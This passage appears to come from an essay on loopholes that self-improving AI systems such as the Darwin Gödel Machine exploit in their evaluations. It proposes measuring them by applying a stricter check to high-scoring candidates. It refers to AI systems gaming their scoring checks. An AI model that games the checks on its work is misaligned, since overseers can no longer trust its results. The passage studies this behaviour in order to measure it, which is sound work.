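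Both groups reported the loopholes in their original papers on the experiments, within months of encountering them, and neither seems to have found this awkward. Clune worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and had helped to organise the 2018 collection, which may explain some of this openness. But these are still accounts of particular cases. Loopholes would be easier to count here than they were for Sims or Krcah, because the systems save the programs they generate. Someone could take every high-scoring candidate from a set of runs, apply a stricter check that had played no part in selection, and report the share that failed, as Qi and colleagues did with 414 patches.
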